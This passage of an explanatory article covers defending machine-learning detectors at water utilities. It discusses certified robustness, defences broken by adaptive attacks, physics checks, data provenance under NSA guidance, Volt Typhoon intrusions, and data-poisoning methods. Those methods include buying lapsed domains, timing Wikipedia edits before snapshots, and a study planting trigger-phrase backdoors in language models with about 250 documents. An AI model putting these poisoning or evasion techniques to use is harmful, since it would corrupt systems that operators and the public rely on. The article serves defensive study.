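Let p_A be the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The output then stays the same for every change δ whose length, the square root of the sum of its squared parts, is less than

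R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so

R ≈ 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. When an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ, but much of it still overlaps the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues worked out which model would lose the most votes from such a move and showed that even this model keeps its answer when δ is shorter than R. In the example, a change of length 1 could cut the winner's share from 99 per cent to as little as about 63 per cent. At 1.16 the share could fall to one half, and the guarantee ends. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works internally.

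For sensor readings, what 1.16 means depends on the units. Suppose the water plant's engineers scale forty signals so that one unit is the normal standard deviation of each, which for the tank level is 20 centimetres. If an attacker falsified only the tank level, an error of up to 23 centimetres would not change the detector's verdict. The same limit would allow errors of 0.58 units on each of four signals, or 0.18 units on each of the forty. If the detector examines ten successive readings together, the limit covers all ten, so a steady error in the level could be only about 7 centimetres.

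An attacker who wants to hide a one-metre rise has to change the level reading by five units, far more than the certificate covers. Smoothing also guarantees only that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct. If the detector misses a slow leak without an attack, it will still miss the leak under any change within the certified range.

Raising σ extends the guarantee to a larger radius but makes the inputs harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on ImageNet. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classified correctly with a proof covering the stated radius.

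| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small for an image. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change one pixel by its full range, or 100 pixels by about a tenth of their range each.

The vote also takes time. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program has to estimate it by sampling. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99, as in the worked example, the program needs at least 688 noisy copies, and 688 are enough only if the model puts every one in the same class. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on 2019 hardware.

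Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force abstentions by altering an input so that the vote is nearly even. In a plant that would be an attack on availability, and the operator has to decide beforehand what happens when the detector abstains.

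Standard smoothing treats every signal alike, although a sealed flow meter is harder to falsify than a temperature from a public weather service. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify larger changes in some directions than in others. An operator could use one to allow for larger changes in the signals that an attacker can reach more easily.

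Formal verification, the third approach, uses logical or algebraic methods to check whether any allowed change could alter a network's output. It needs no noise or voting, but it scales badly. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. One small verified model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent and a clean accuracy of 44.73 per cent. The approach may suit infrastructure better than image recognition, because a model that reads forty sensors can be much smaller than one that recognises photographs.

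### Defences that broke

Other defences act on the input and leave the model unchanged. A preprocessing defence is meant to clean the input before it reaches the model, for instance by rounding values or removing noise. An input detector is a second model that checks inputs for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious ones. Both appeal to operators because neither requires retraining a model that already works.

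Defences against manipulated inputs have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting such inputs, and that later work found detection to be as hard as building a robust model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. Their developers had already tried to test these defences with adaptive attacks, but the tests were incomplete.

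Many defences failed because they made attacks harder to find without removing the weakness. For example, a preprocessing step might round each reading to the nearest whole number. A tiny change usually makes no difference after rounding, so an attack program that searches for the most damaging direction of change finds none and stops. The defence then scores well in tests, even though harmful inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by replacing it with a smooth approximation while calculating the attack.

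RobustBench records several such corrections. One defence added a component to an adversarially trained model and scored 71.28 per cent against the standard attacks. When testers used attacks built for the original model, the score fell to 64.20 per cent, slightly below the original's 66.56. Another defence dropped from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent. The current second-placed model lost only about two points under an adaptive attack, falling from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent.

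Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, and concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each one. A high score from an automatic test suite is therefore weak evidence that a new defence works, which is one reason to require adaptive testing before accepting it. Research on language models in 2025 similarly found that defences that had stopped known attacks often failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

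### What physics can rule out

A plant offers a kind of defence that a photograph does not, because its readings have to obey physical laws. Water that flows into a tank must either raise the level or flow out again. If A is the tank's cross-section, h its level, and q_in and q_out the flows, then over a time Δt

h_new − h_old = (q_in − q_out) Δt / A

A program can calculate both sides from the sensors and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the tank has a cross-section of 100 square metres, with 300 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 100 flowing out. The level should rise by about 3.3 centimetres a minute. If an attacker freezes the level reading to hide an overflow, the check detects the contradiction within minutes, however normal the frozen value looks. The check needs no training, so an attacker can't poison it through the historian.

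The attacker can defeat the check by falsifying a second signal. If the inflow meter also reads 100 cubic metres an hour, the two flows cancel, so the level should stay constant and the false readings are consistent. A second meter farther up the pipe would reveal the false readings unless the attacker controls that one too. Each independent sensor adds another signal the attacker must falsify, but an attacker who controls every term in an equation can always choose values that satisfy it. Similarly, an injection that follows the power grid's own equations leaves the residual in the usual test unchanged.

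Real meters are imprecise, so the check also needs a tolerance, which a patient attacker can exploit. If the engineers allow a mismatch of half a centimetre a minute, an attacker can falsify the level by 30 centimetres in an hour without exceeding the tolerance. Adding up the mismatches over time would catch this steady drift. But a slightly miscalibrated flow meter also produces a steady drift, so the operator would get either more false alarms or more maintenance work.

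Where a check gets its readings may matter as much as the equation it uses. Against Erba and colleagues' attacker, a check at the supervisory level would have received the same false values as the learned detector, while a check inside a controller would have received the true values. If a sensor is compromised, the controller also receives the false value, so the operator needs a separate instrument, ideally with its own wiring, such as a float switch that stops the pump when the tank is full.

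Attackers can also learn the constraints that valid inputs must satisfy. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method by Sheatsley and co-workers that infers these constraints from data and then adjusts each attack until it meets them. The method worked against models that detect network intrusion and phishing. Erba and colleagues' white-box attack on the water testbed supports the same conclusion.

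### Small changes everywhere, or large changes in a few places

Image researchers usually assume the attacker can change every pixel a little. Mądry and colleagues chose their limit to reflect what looks similar to a person, and called for broader definitions of similarity in later research. A small limit on every input poorly describes an OT attacker, who may control two sensors out of forty and can set them to any value.

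On a level sensor with a range of five metres, the CIFAR-10 limit of 8 out of 255 allows a change of about 16 centimetres, and it allows a similar fraction of the range on every other sensor. An attacker who has compromised only the level sensor cannot change the other 39, but may well want to shift its reading by two metres. A model can therefore score very well under the image limit without having been tested against the attack its operator fears.

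Real cases of evasion support this concern, because the attackers had no reason to keep their changes small in the mathematical sense. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and co-workers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimised changes that researchers study. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people who wore masks or presented pictures of someone else.

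In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the set of allowed changes, S, can be any set, not just one of small changes. Engineers could define it as every change to any two sensors that still satisfies the plant's physical equations. The worst case is then harder to find, and image leaderboards no longer indicate how well the trained model will do. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, applies several kinds of limit to each model because a test under only one can hide the worst failures.

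Voting can also give a guarantee against a few large changes. Suppose engineers divide the forty sensors into eight groups of five and train a separate detector on each group. An attacker who controls two sensors can change at most two votes, whatever values the sensors report. If seven detectors vote for an alarm and one against, the worst result is five to three, and the alarm stands. But each detector receives only five signals and may miss a contradiction between signals in different groups, such as a pump that runs while a distant tank fails to fill. Engineers can only find out whether the vote is still accurate enough by testing it on the plant's own data.

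Training cannot protect a detector if the attacker controls enough sensors to reproduce a normal day's readings exactly. A detector that relies on those sensors then has no way to distinguish the attack from normal operation, as happened with full replay on the simulated water network. Detecting such an attack requires a measurement that the attacker cannot manipulate.

### What an operator can claim, and at what price

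An operator who uses adversarial training can claim that the model withstood particular attacks, within a set limit, at a measured rate. Smoothing supports a stronger but narrower claim about a single verdict, for example that no change smaller than 1.16 units would have altered it, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the certificate is wrong. With a physical check, the operator can claim that an attacker would need access to at least the level sensor and one flow meter to hide an overflow, and would have to falsify their readings so that they agree. This claim is the easiest of the three to explain to a plant manager, and it shows which instruments to protect first.

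The loss of accuracy can be severe for a system that produces a result every minute. If a defence made the water-plant detector wrong in one more normal minute out of every 100, the plant would have about 5,250 more false alarms a year, or 14 a day. The losses of 7 or 8 points on image tasks do not carry over directly to sensor data, so the operator has to measure the loss on the plant's own records.

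The methods also slow the system down at different stages. Adversarial training requires several times as much computation for each retraining but adds nothing to the time per verdict, unless the operator also moves to a larger network. Smoothing multiplies the work for every verdict by the number of noisy copies. A detector that reports once a minute could probably process several hundred copies in time on ordinary hardware, but a control loop that must respond within milliseconds could not. The tank equation takes a few arithmetic operations, so even an old controller can run it.

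All these claims depend on training data that no attacker has tampered with. If an attacker has poisoned that data so that the detector classifies an overflow as normal, smoothing can certify the wrong classification as readily as a correct one.

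## How can an operator know that training data can be trusted?

A water plant can restrict who edits the setting for an ordinary alarm limit. In a learned detector the limit comes from data, so anyone who can alter the data can move the limit without touching the program. Suppose engineers set the threshold τ just above the error on 99.5 per cent of a year's readings, the rule Erba and colleagues used in their water experiments. At one reading a minute, 2,628 of the year's 525,600 readings lie above τ. If an attacker corrupts slightly more readings than that, about 44 hours' worth scattered over the year, and makes their errors large enough, τ rises to the size of those errors. The detector will then miss any sabotage that produces smaller errors.

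NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives the general principle that a model's decision rule comes from its training data, so whoever controls the data also controls the rule. NSA wrote this information sheet with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom for readers including critical infrastructure operators. A plant that requires a second person's approval for a new alarm limit has the same reason to control who can write to the historian. Security staff may overlook this because old flow readings are rarely secret, but the plant has to protect their accuracy.

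### What the joint guidance asks for

NSA and its partners say that anyone who takes in outside data must make sure that it was not compromised before it arrived and that nobody can compromise it afterwards. When the data arrives, the operator should check it for malicious or inaccurate material as far as possible, refuse to store anything suspicious, and digitally sign the rest. The measures for protecting it afterwards are mostly cryptographic.

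The simplest check is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. The common method SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and changing one reading in the file from 6.2 to 6.3 produces an entirely different one. An engineer who stored the hash in January can recompute it in June to see whether the file has changed. However, an intruder who can rewrite both the file and the stored hash can change the data without causing a mismatch.

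A digital signature makes that harder. Creating one requires a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the new version. The signature methods should also resist quantum computers, a sensible precaution for plants that keep equipment and records for decades.

Signatures on separate files don't show whether someone has removed a file or put an old version back. For that, the guidance calls for a provenance database, a signed ledger of every change to which users can add entries but from which they cannot erase any. One common way to build such a ledger is to link each entry to the one before it. If r_n is the n-th record and H is the hash function, the ledger stores

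h_n = H(r_n, h_{n−1})

Because each hash depends on the previous one, changing record 5,000 changes every hash from there on. A computer can recalculate them all in seconds, so the links alone would not stop an administrator who controls the whole ledger from altering records undetected. The operator also has to store the latest hash somewhere this administrator cannot change it, such as with an outside auditor. NSA's stated aim is that no single entity can manipulate the data undetected. A plant does not meet that aim if one person runs the historian, the ledger and the signing keys.

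Access control limits who can change the data. The NSA recommends sorting data by sensitivity and required protection, setting permissions to match, and using encryption and certified storage. For plant data, permission to write matters more than permission to read. Encryption protects the data from outsiders but not from a contractor with a valid login.

Engineers cleaning data in an append-only ledger cannot overwrite a reading they know is wrong. They add the corrected value as a new entry and document the change, so an investigator can later see both values and who made the change. NSA accepts that operators may sometimes need to delete old material. An attacker could exploit the resulting gap unless the ledger also records the deletion.

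Each time a training run opens the database, the system should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, NSA tells the operator to abort the training and audit the whole database. This is the right rule for a forged record, but it keeps the old detector in service during the audit, and that detector raises more false alarms as conditions at the plant change. An attacker who cannot forge a record could damage one and block retraining for weeks. A separate, verified copy of the data would let the engineers resume from the last point they trust.

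Much of the training data is outside the operator's control when a supplier trained the model. NSA suggests requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free of "known" compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier who has never looked for poison can sign it in good faith. NSA also suggests that suppliers describe their filtering methods and provide test results as evidence, which an operator could use to tell a careful supplier from one who has only signed the form. Digital signatures on the finished model's weights protect it during delivery, but they don't show whether its training data was clean.

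### Buying lapsed web addresses

A water utility may never download a public dataset, but the suppliers of its language models and image classifiers probably do. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone training on them has to download the pictures from their original sites, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker could exploit this delay by replacing pictures after the list was compiled. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the person who downloads a picture gets a different one from the one the list's compiler saw.

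When a website owner's lease on a domain name lapses, anyone can buy the name and serve new content from the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker spending less than $60 a year could control at least 0.01 per cent of each training dataset they priced. For LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million images, that comes to some 40,000 of them.

An attack can succeed with far fewer images. In one test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model on the result. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model misclassified a chosen image as the class they wanted. Because they could not change the captions, they looked for images whose captions already suited the attack, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The $60 figure is therefore the price of some control over the dataset, and a particular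 attack may cost more.

They also checked whether anyone still downloads these collections. They bought six lapsed domains for each collection, served no pictures, and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also searched for real attacks of this kind and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

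Criminals already use lapsed domains for other purposes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 shops that still loaded code from the old address then served their customers a program that stole card numbers. An attacker could use the same kind of access to poison a dataset that includes content from a lapsed domain.

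As a countermeasure, the compiler of the list can publish a hash h = H(x) of each original picture x, and the downloader keeps a new copy x′ only if H(x′) = h. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six collections added SHA-256 hashes. The check catches essentially every changed picture, but it has practical limits.

One limit of hash checks is that somebody has to run them. Two older face datasets had hashes before the study, but for each of them only one of the six most popular download scripts verified the hashes.

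Hash checks also reject files with harmless edits. Carlini and colleagues compared their 2018 copy of a collection of 3.3 million images with what the same addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A downloader that required an exact match would have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving images, many of them perhaps only resized or saved in a new format. Looser hashes tolerate such edits, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes them. A plant would have the same problem if a new version of its data historian exported readings with one fewer decimal place. Every hash would fail although no reading had materially changed, and after a few such failures staff might start to override the check.

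A hash also gives no protection if an attacker replaced the picture before the compiler hashed it. COYO-700M, another image list, took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release, an attacker with less than $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1 per cent of its images. Hashing each picture on collection would have recorded the original, but a compiler who waited until the list was complete could have hashed an attacker's replacement.

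### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning works on collections that publish their content as well as their index. Wikipedia discourages automated copying of its live pages and offers complete snapshots instead, which developers use to train language models. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely get into a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot program will reach a page can edit the page just before then. Even if a volunteer restores the page ten minutes later, the snapshot keeps the false version.

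When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, it took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its programs copied the articles in order of identification number at a nearly constant speed. From past snapshots, the researchers could predict to within about 30 minutes when most articles would be copied. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32 per cent of corrections took more than an hour. From both results, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits to 6.5 per cent of articles into a snapshot.

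NSA repeats the 6.5 per cent figure as the share that malicious actors could poison, which overstates the certainty of the estimate. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, and their estimate leaves out Wikipedia's other defences, such as blocked addresses and limits on how fast one user can edit. They doubted that an attacker would reach 6.5 per cent in practice. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again. The same calculation gave between 0.95 and 25.3 per cent for smaller language editions, with a median of 8.2 per cent. The differences between these figures matter little if an attacker needs to poison only a few articles.

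The countermeasures make the attacker hold the false version in place for longer. One is to visit the articles in random order. If editors take Δ hours on average to correct a page and the snapshot takes T hours, the protected share is roughly

1 − Δ/T

With Δ = 2.5 and T = 24, this is just under 90 per cent. The other option is to hold the snapshot back and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent.

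Both measures depend on an editor noticing the false edit. An attacker can pick neglected articles or languages with few moderators, or use several accounts to restore a false edit after its removal. A change that looks reasonable to a person but misleads a model may go unnoticed however long the waiting period is. Pages gathered from the open web are even harder to protect because they have no original copy to hash and no trusted editor. For these pages, NSA suggests accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. It advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use such data for now.

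Both attacks could take similar forms at a plant. A load-forecasting team that downloads ten years of temperatures again for each retraining trusts the weather service to supply the same history every time. Checking each download against a stored hash would reveal any change. If a plant retrains on the first of every month using the previous month's readings, an attacker can predict when to tamper with them. Holding new readings for some weeks before training on them would help, provided that somebody compares them with maintenance records and independent meters during that time.

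### Signed readings can still be false

Web data has an advantage that plant data lacks. If a picture changes after someone adds it to a list, an original exists somewhere to compare it with. A sensor reading is the only record of a moment that has passed. Let p be the true pressure in a pipe, r the value that the plant first signs and stores, and d the value in the training set. A valid signature shows that

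d = r

but the detector needs data for which r is also close to p, and no cryptographic check can establish that. If an attacker falsifies the reading before the plant signs it, the training set contains poison with a perfect record of provenance. NSA acknowledges a similar limit for content credentials, the signed histories that some cameras and editing programs attach to pictures: the history alone does not show whether the content is true.

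Signing a reading closer to the sensor leaves fewer places where someone can change the value before it is signed. Many older controllers lack the computing power to sign readings. A plant can put a small computer beside the controller to sign each reading on its way out, but that computer will sign whatever the controller sends, even if the value has already been changed.

Take one reading from a pressure sensor on the main pipe leaving the invented water plant. At 3.14 a.m. the true pressure is 6.2 bar. The sensor covers 0 to 10 bar and reports it as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so it sends

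4 + 16 × (6.2 / 10) = 13.92 milliamperes

The controller turns this back into 6.2 bar and passes it on. The table follows the value from there to the training set.

| Step | Who could alter the reading | What would show it | What stays undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe and sensor | A technician, a contractor or an intruder on site | A second gauge on the same pipe; a calibration test | An error within the gauges' tolerance; a false value on both gauges |
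| Controller | Anyone with access to the programming workstation | Comparison of the running program with a signed, approved copy | A wrong setting in the approved copy |
| Plant network | An intruder between the controller and the historian | A signature added at the controller or right beside it | Anything false before the signature |
| Historian | A database administrator, a contractor with write access or the user of a stolen login | The ledger, with its latest hash stored elsewhere | A swapped sensor name or unit, if the ledger covers only values |
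| Export and cleaning | A data engineer, a vendor or the author of the cleaning script | A signature on each revision; a second person who reruns the script on the signed originals | A harmful rule that reviewers find reasonable |
| Training run | Whoever chooses the dates or can write to the training server | The certificate check; a list of the records each model used | Every false reading that arrived intact from an earlier step |

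Suppose an intruder reaches the programming workstation and changes the sensor's range in the controller from 10 bar to 9. The current is still 13.92 milliamperes, but the controller now calculates 0.62 × 9 = 5.58 bar. The signing computer signs 5.58, the historian stores it, and every later check confirms that nobody has changed it since. After some months of such readings, the engineers retrain the detector, and it learns that 5.58 bar is normal when this pump is running.

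The intruder then restores the correct range and later opens a valve that lets water escape. The pressure falls to about 5.6 bar, which the sensor reports correctly, but the detector raises no alarm. No reading is false during the attack, so a search for manipulated live data would find nothing. The evidence is in the old controller settings and in any gauge that still showed 6.2 bar while the historian recorded 5.58.

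That gauge is the most useful control in the example, although it involves no cryptography. A technician who reads it once a week and writes the value in a separate log would catch a 10 per cent error on the first visit, but could miss a smaller one. If the two instruments normally disagree by up to 2 per cent, an attacker can shift the record by about 0.1 bar unnoticed. Whether so small a shift would help the attacker depends on how sensitive the detector is to pressure.

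The historian step has its own weakness, because a reading means little without its description. If someone swaps the names of two pressure sensors, the readings are still genuine, but the detector is trained with them matched to the wrong pipes. NSA warns that modified metadata, the information that describes the data, puts the whole AI system at risk, and recommends checking metadata for completeness and consistency before training. The ledger should therefore cover the sensor's name, unit, location and calibration date as well as the reading.

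### Labels, logs and other human records

Models that predict failures or recognise attacks also learn from labels, and an attacker who can edit the labels does not have to falsify any readings. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) describes several attacks that only flip labels. If the person who assigns each label signs it, the operator can detect later tampering. A second person who labels a random sample without seeing the first answers can find carelessness or a dishonest insider. Neither measure helps against an attacker who leaves the labels correct and alters the examples, as Severi and colleagues did with malware files and Carlini and colleagues did with pictures.

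Many training labels at a plant come indirectly from maintenance logs. A model that predicts bearing failures, for example, learns from the failure dates that technicians recorded. If somebody changes each date to one three weeks later, the model learns that three weeks of strong vibration are harmless. Engineers also use the log to decide which periods to leave out of an anomaly detector's training data, so a false entry about a pump overhaul could remove the days that show how the pump behaves under heavy load. Other records can expose a false entry, because a real overhaul should also appear in the parts inventory, the contractor's invoice and the pump's count of running hours. Careless record-keeping produces the same discrepancies, though, so a plant whose technicians wait until Friday afternoon to fill in their logs will find many that don't involve tampering.

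Engineers create synthetic data when real examples are scarce, for instance by simulating the sabotage that a detector should recognise. Provenance can show more about this data than about sensor readings, because the data can be regenerated. If the engineers sign the simulator's code, its settings and the starting number of its random generator, anyone can rerun it and compare the output's hash. A match shows that nobody altered the data after the run, but not that the simulation resembles the plant. If the simulator exaggerates the leak rate, the detector will learn to recognise only large leaks. If the engineers fitted the simulator to poisoned historian data, it will reproduce the poison in examples that look new. Engineers also enlarge datasets with altered copies of existing examples. NSA asks for these copies to go into the database as new entries with documented changes, so that an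 auditor can trace them to the originals.

An attacker can poison training data through feedback from control-room staff, without access to the database. In some systems, when staff dismiss an alarm as false, the program adds the readings to its examples of normal behaviour. The attacker causes a series of small, harmless disturbances and waits for tired staff to dismiss them, and the readings then enter the training data as normal behaviour. NSA says that feedback needs the same security standards as training data and that the operator should validate the model each time new feedback goes in. A plant could hold dismissed alarms in a queue until an engineer has found a physical cause for each. Signatures are less useful where everyone in the control room shares one login, because they show only that somebody on the shift pressed the button.

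Data that vendors hold is the hardest to check. A vendor may train one detector on readings from dozens of plants, and an operator has no way to inspect the other customers' sensors or staff. Poisoned data from one customer could affect all the others. A contract can require the vendor to keep a ledger, list the sources and dates behind each version of the model, and report any compromise among those sources, but the vendor may still fail to detect one.

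### Learning while an intruder is present

The threats so far all involve records that are false, missing or wrongly described, but a detector can also learn the wrong patterns from accurate records. A network detector learns which machines normally communicate, at what hours and through which accounts. If an intruder is already moving through the network while engineers record this traffic, the detector learns to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

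Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, shows why this is a practical concern. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory issued with NSA, the FBI and other agencies, confirmed break-ins at organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. The group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. The agencies judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical operations. If engineers at such a victim had trained a detector on the past year's network traffic, the group could have been in the network for that whole year.

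A detector could also easily mistake Volt Typhoon's activity for normal work. According to CISA, the group relies mainly on valid accounts and administration tools that are already installed, and it may at times have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. At one water utility, it moved over nine months from a file server to other machines, and finally to a server next to the operational technology. Connections saved on that server potentially gave it access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. A detector trained during those nine months could have learned that an administrator's account regularly opens remote sessions on these machines. Stolen accounts also weaken signatures, because an intruder who can use an employee's signing key can produce valid signatures in the employee's name.

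The best-documented case at a named utility is that of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) reports that intruders were in the utility's systems from February 2023 until they were discovered that November. The utility had installed a monitoring platform from the security company Dragos in August, according to CyberInsider, but a warning from the FBI led to the discovery. Any system that started learning the network's normal traffic in August would have had three months of the intruders' traffic in its training data.

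There is no evidence that a detector at Littleton learned to treat the intruder as normal. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* reports that the company's specialists used the platform to find the group's movements close to the OT once they knew to look. It also lists mixed office and OT traffic on one network among the utility's earlier problems, whereas MITRE's *Dark Reading* summary credits network separation with keeping the intruders out of the OT. The accounts are compatible if the separation was partial, but the details are uncertain because the sources are short summaries and a vendor's promotional case study.

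CISA's findings of stolen passwords, copied plant diagrams and deleted logs come mostly from office networks. They are strong evidence that a baseline of network traffic may include an intruder's activity, but much weaker evidence about a baseline of tank levels and pressures, which an intruder affects only by interfering with the process or its sensors. Intruders may now be moving further into plant networks. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, said that a group closely linked to Volt Typhoon was "getting inside the control loop" at American utilities in 2025, according to a press report that SoylentNews reposted. In October 2026 a senior CISA official described actors tied to Beijing as embedding themselves in infrastructure, including OT, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. Neither said that anyone had falsified a plant's training data.

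Official advice on detection has the same problem. CISA tells operators to measure a baseline of normal operations and network traffic, but it also says they "should assume significant dwell time", meaning that an intruder may have been present long before anyone noticed. The baseline may therefore include the intruder's activity. In April 2026, CISA and its British counterpart again recommended a baseline of normal network activity (Jamison, *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*, 2026). A baseline is still useful because it can reveal a new intruder, but the operator has to investigate the period it covers before treating that period as normal. An absence of alarms is poor evidence that the period was clean.

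Logs that show nothing suspicious are poor evidence too. CISA found that Volt Typhoon selectively cleared logs. Later investigations of the group's attacks on network-management systems found that the intruders had erased or altered logs and other traces in several cases, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026). Log copies help only if they go immediately to a separate system that the plant's own administrator accounts cannot change. The operator also has to keep them long enough, because an investigator with only one year of logs could not see the beginning of a five-year intrusion.

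An operator cannot prove that a network was free of intruders while training data was recorded, but can strengthen the case for it. Specialists can search for intruders first, and the operator can then reset passwords and immediately record fresh traffic. The operator can also use the network's design to list which machines are allowed to communicate. Because the list is not derived from traffic, an intruder's traffic cannot alter it. A Littleton engineer, Josh DeTerra, told Dragos that seeing which addresses should or shouldn't be communicating with each other was "huge". The list will not catch an intruder who stays on permitted routes, and someone has to update it whenever the network changes.

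Provenance records are most valuable when an intrusion is discovered long after it began. If the FBI calls in November about an intruder who arrived in February, an operator with records of the dates covered by each model's training data can identify the models trained on data from those nine months. Without such records, the operator has to suspect every model in the plant.

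## What can be done about poisoned data that gets through?

Provenance checks cannot catch a reading that was already false when the plant signed it, so an operator has to expect some poisoned training data. The harm it can do depends on how much of it an attacker needs, and for language models that amount is surprisingly small.

### How much poison is enough?

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of 72 language models they had trained from scratch with poisoned text. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones got more training text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

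The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was for the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made little difference.

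The result held for two other behaviours, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests. The researchers planted the second in an existing model with 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned ones.

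All these behaviours are simple, and gibberish is the least harmful of them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as acting maliciously in one particular situation, would need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe product, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

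The figure of 250 is a poor guide to the small models in a plant. An attacker has to corrupt slightly more than 0.5 per cent of the readings to control the water-plant detector's alarm threshold. Two years of readings would require twice as many corrupted readings as one year, so the share of poison matters here, not the count. Even for language models, the count does not always decide the outcome. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 and 6,000, a poisoned share of 40 per cent in both cases.

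NSA suggests adding clean data, including slightly altered copies of existing examples, to "outnumber" the poison so that the model forgets it. More clean readings would help with the threshold, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest that more clean data would do little against a backdoor in a language model. Altered copies may not help in either case. If engineers copy the whole dataset without knowing which records are poisoned, they copy the poison too, and its share stays the same.

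### Filtering the data

The NSA recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious records before every training run. This relies on poisoned records being rare and looking different from the rest of the data.

Even when both assumptions hold, a crude filter can fail because the poisoned data changes the statistics the filter uses to detect it. Suppose a filter discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. A tank has nine level readings between 2.90 and 3.10 metres, averaging 3.00, and an attacker adds one of 5.00. The false reading raises the mean to 3.20 and the standard deviation to about 0.64. The filter keeps the false reading because it is now only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean.

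Robust statistics avoids this by using measures that a few extreme values cannot move far. One is the median absolute deviation:

MAD = 1.486 × median(|r_i − median(r)|)

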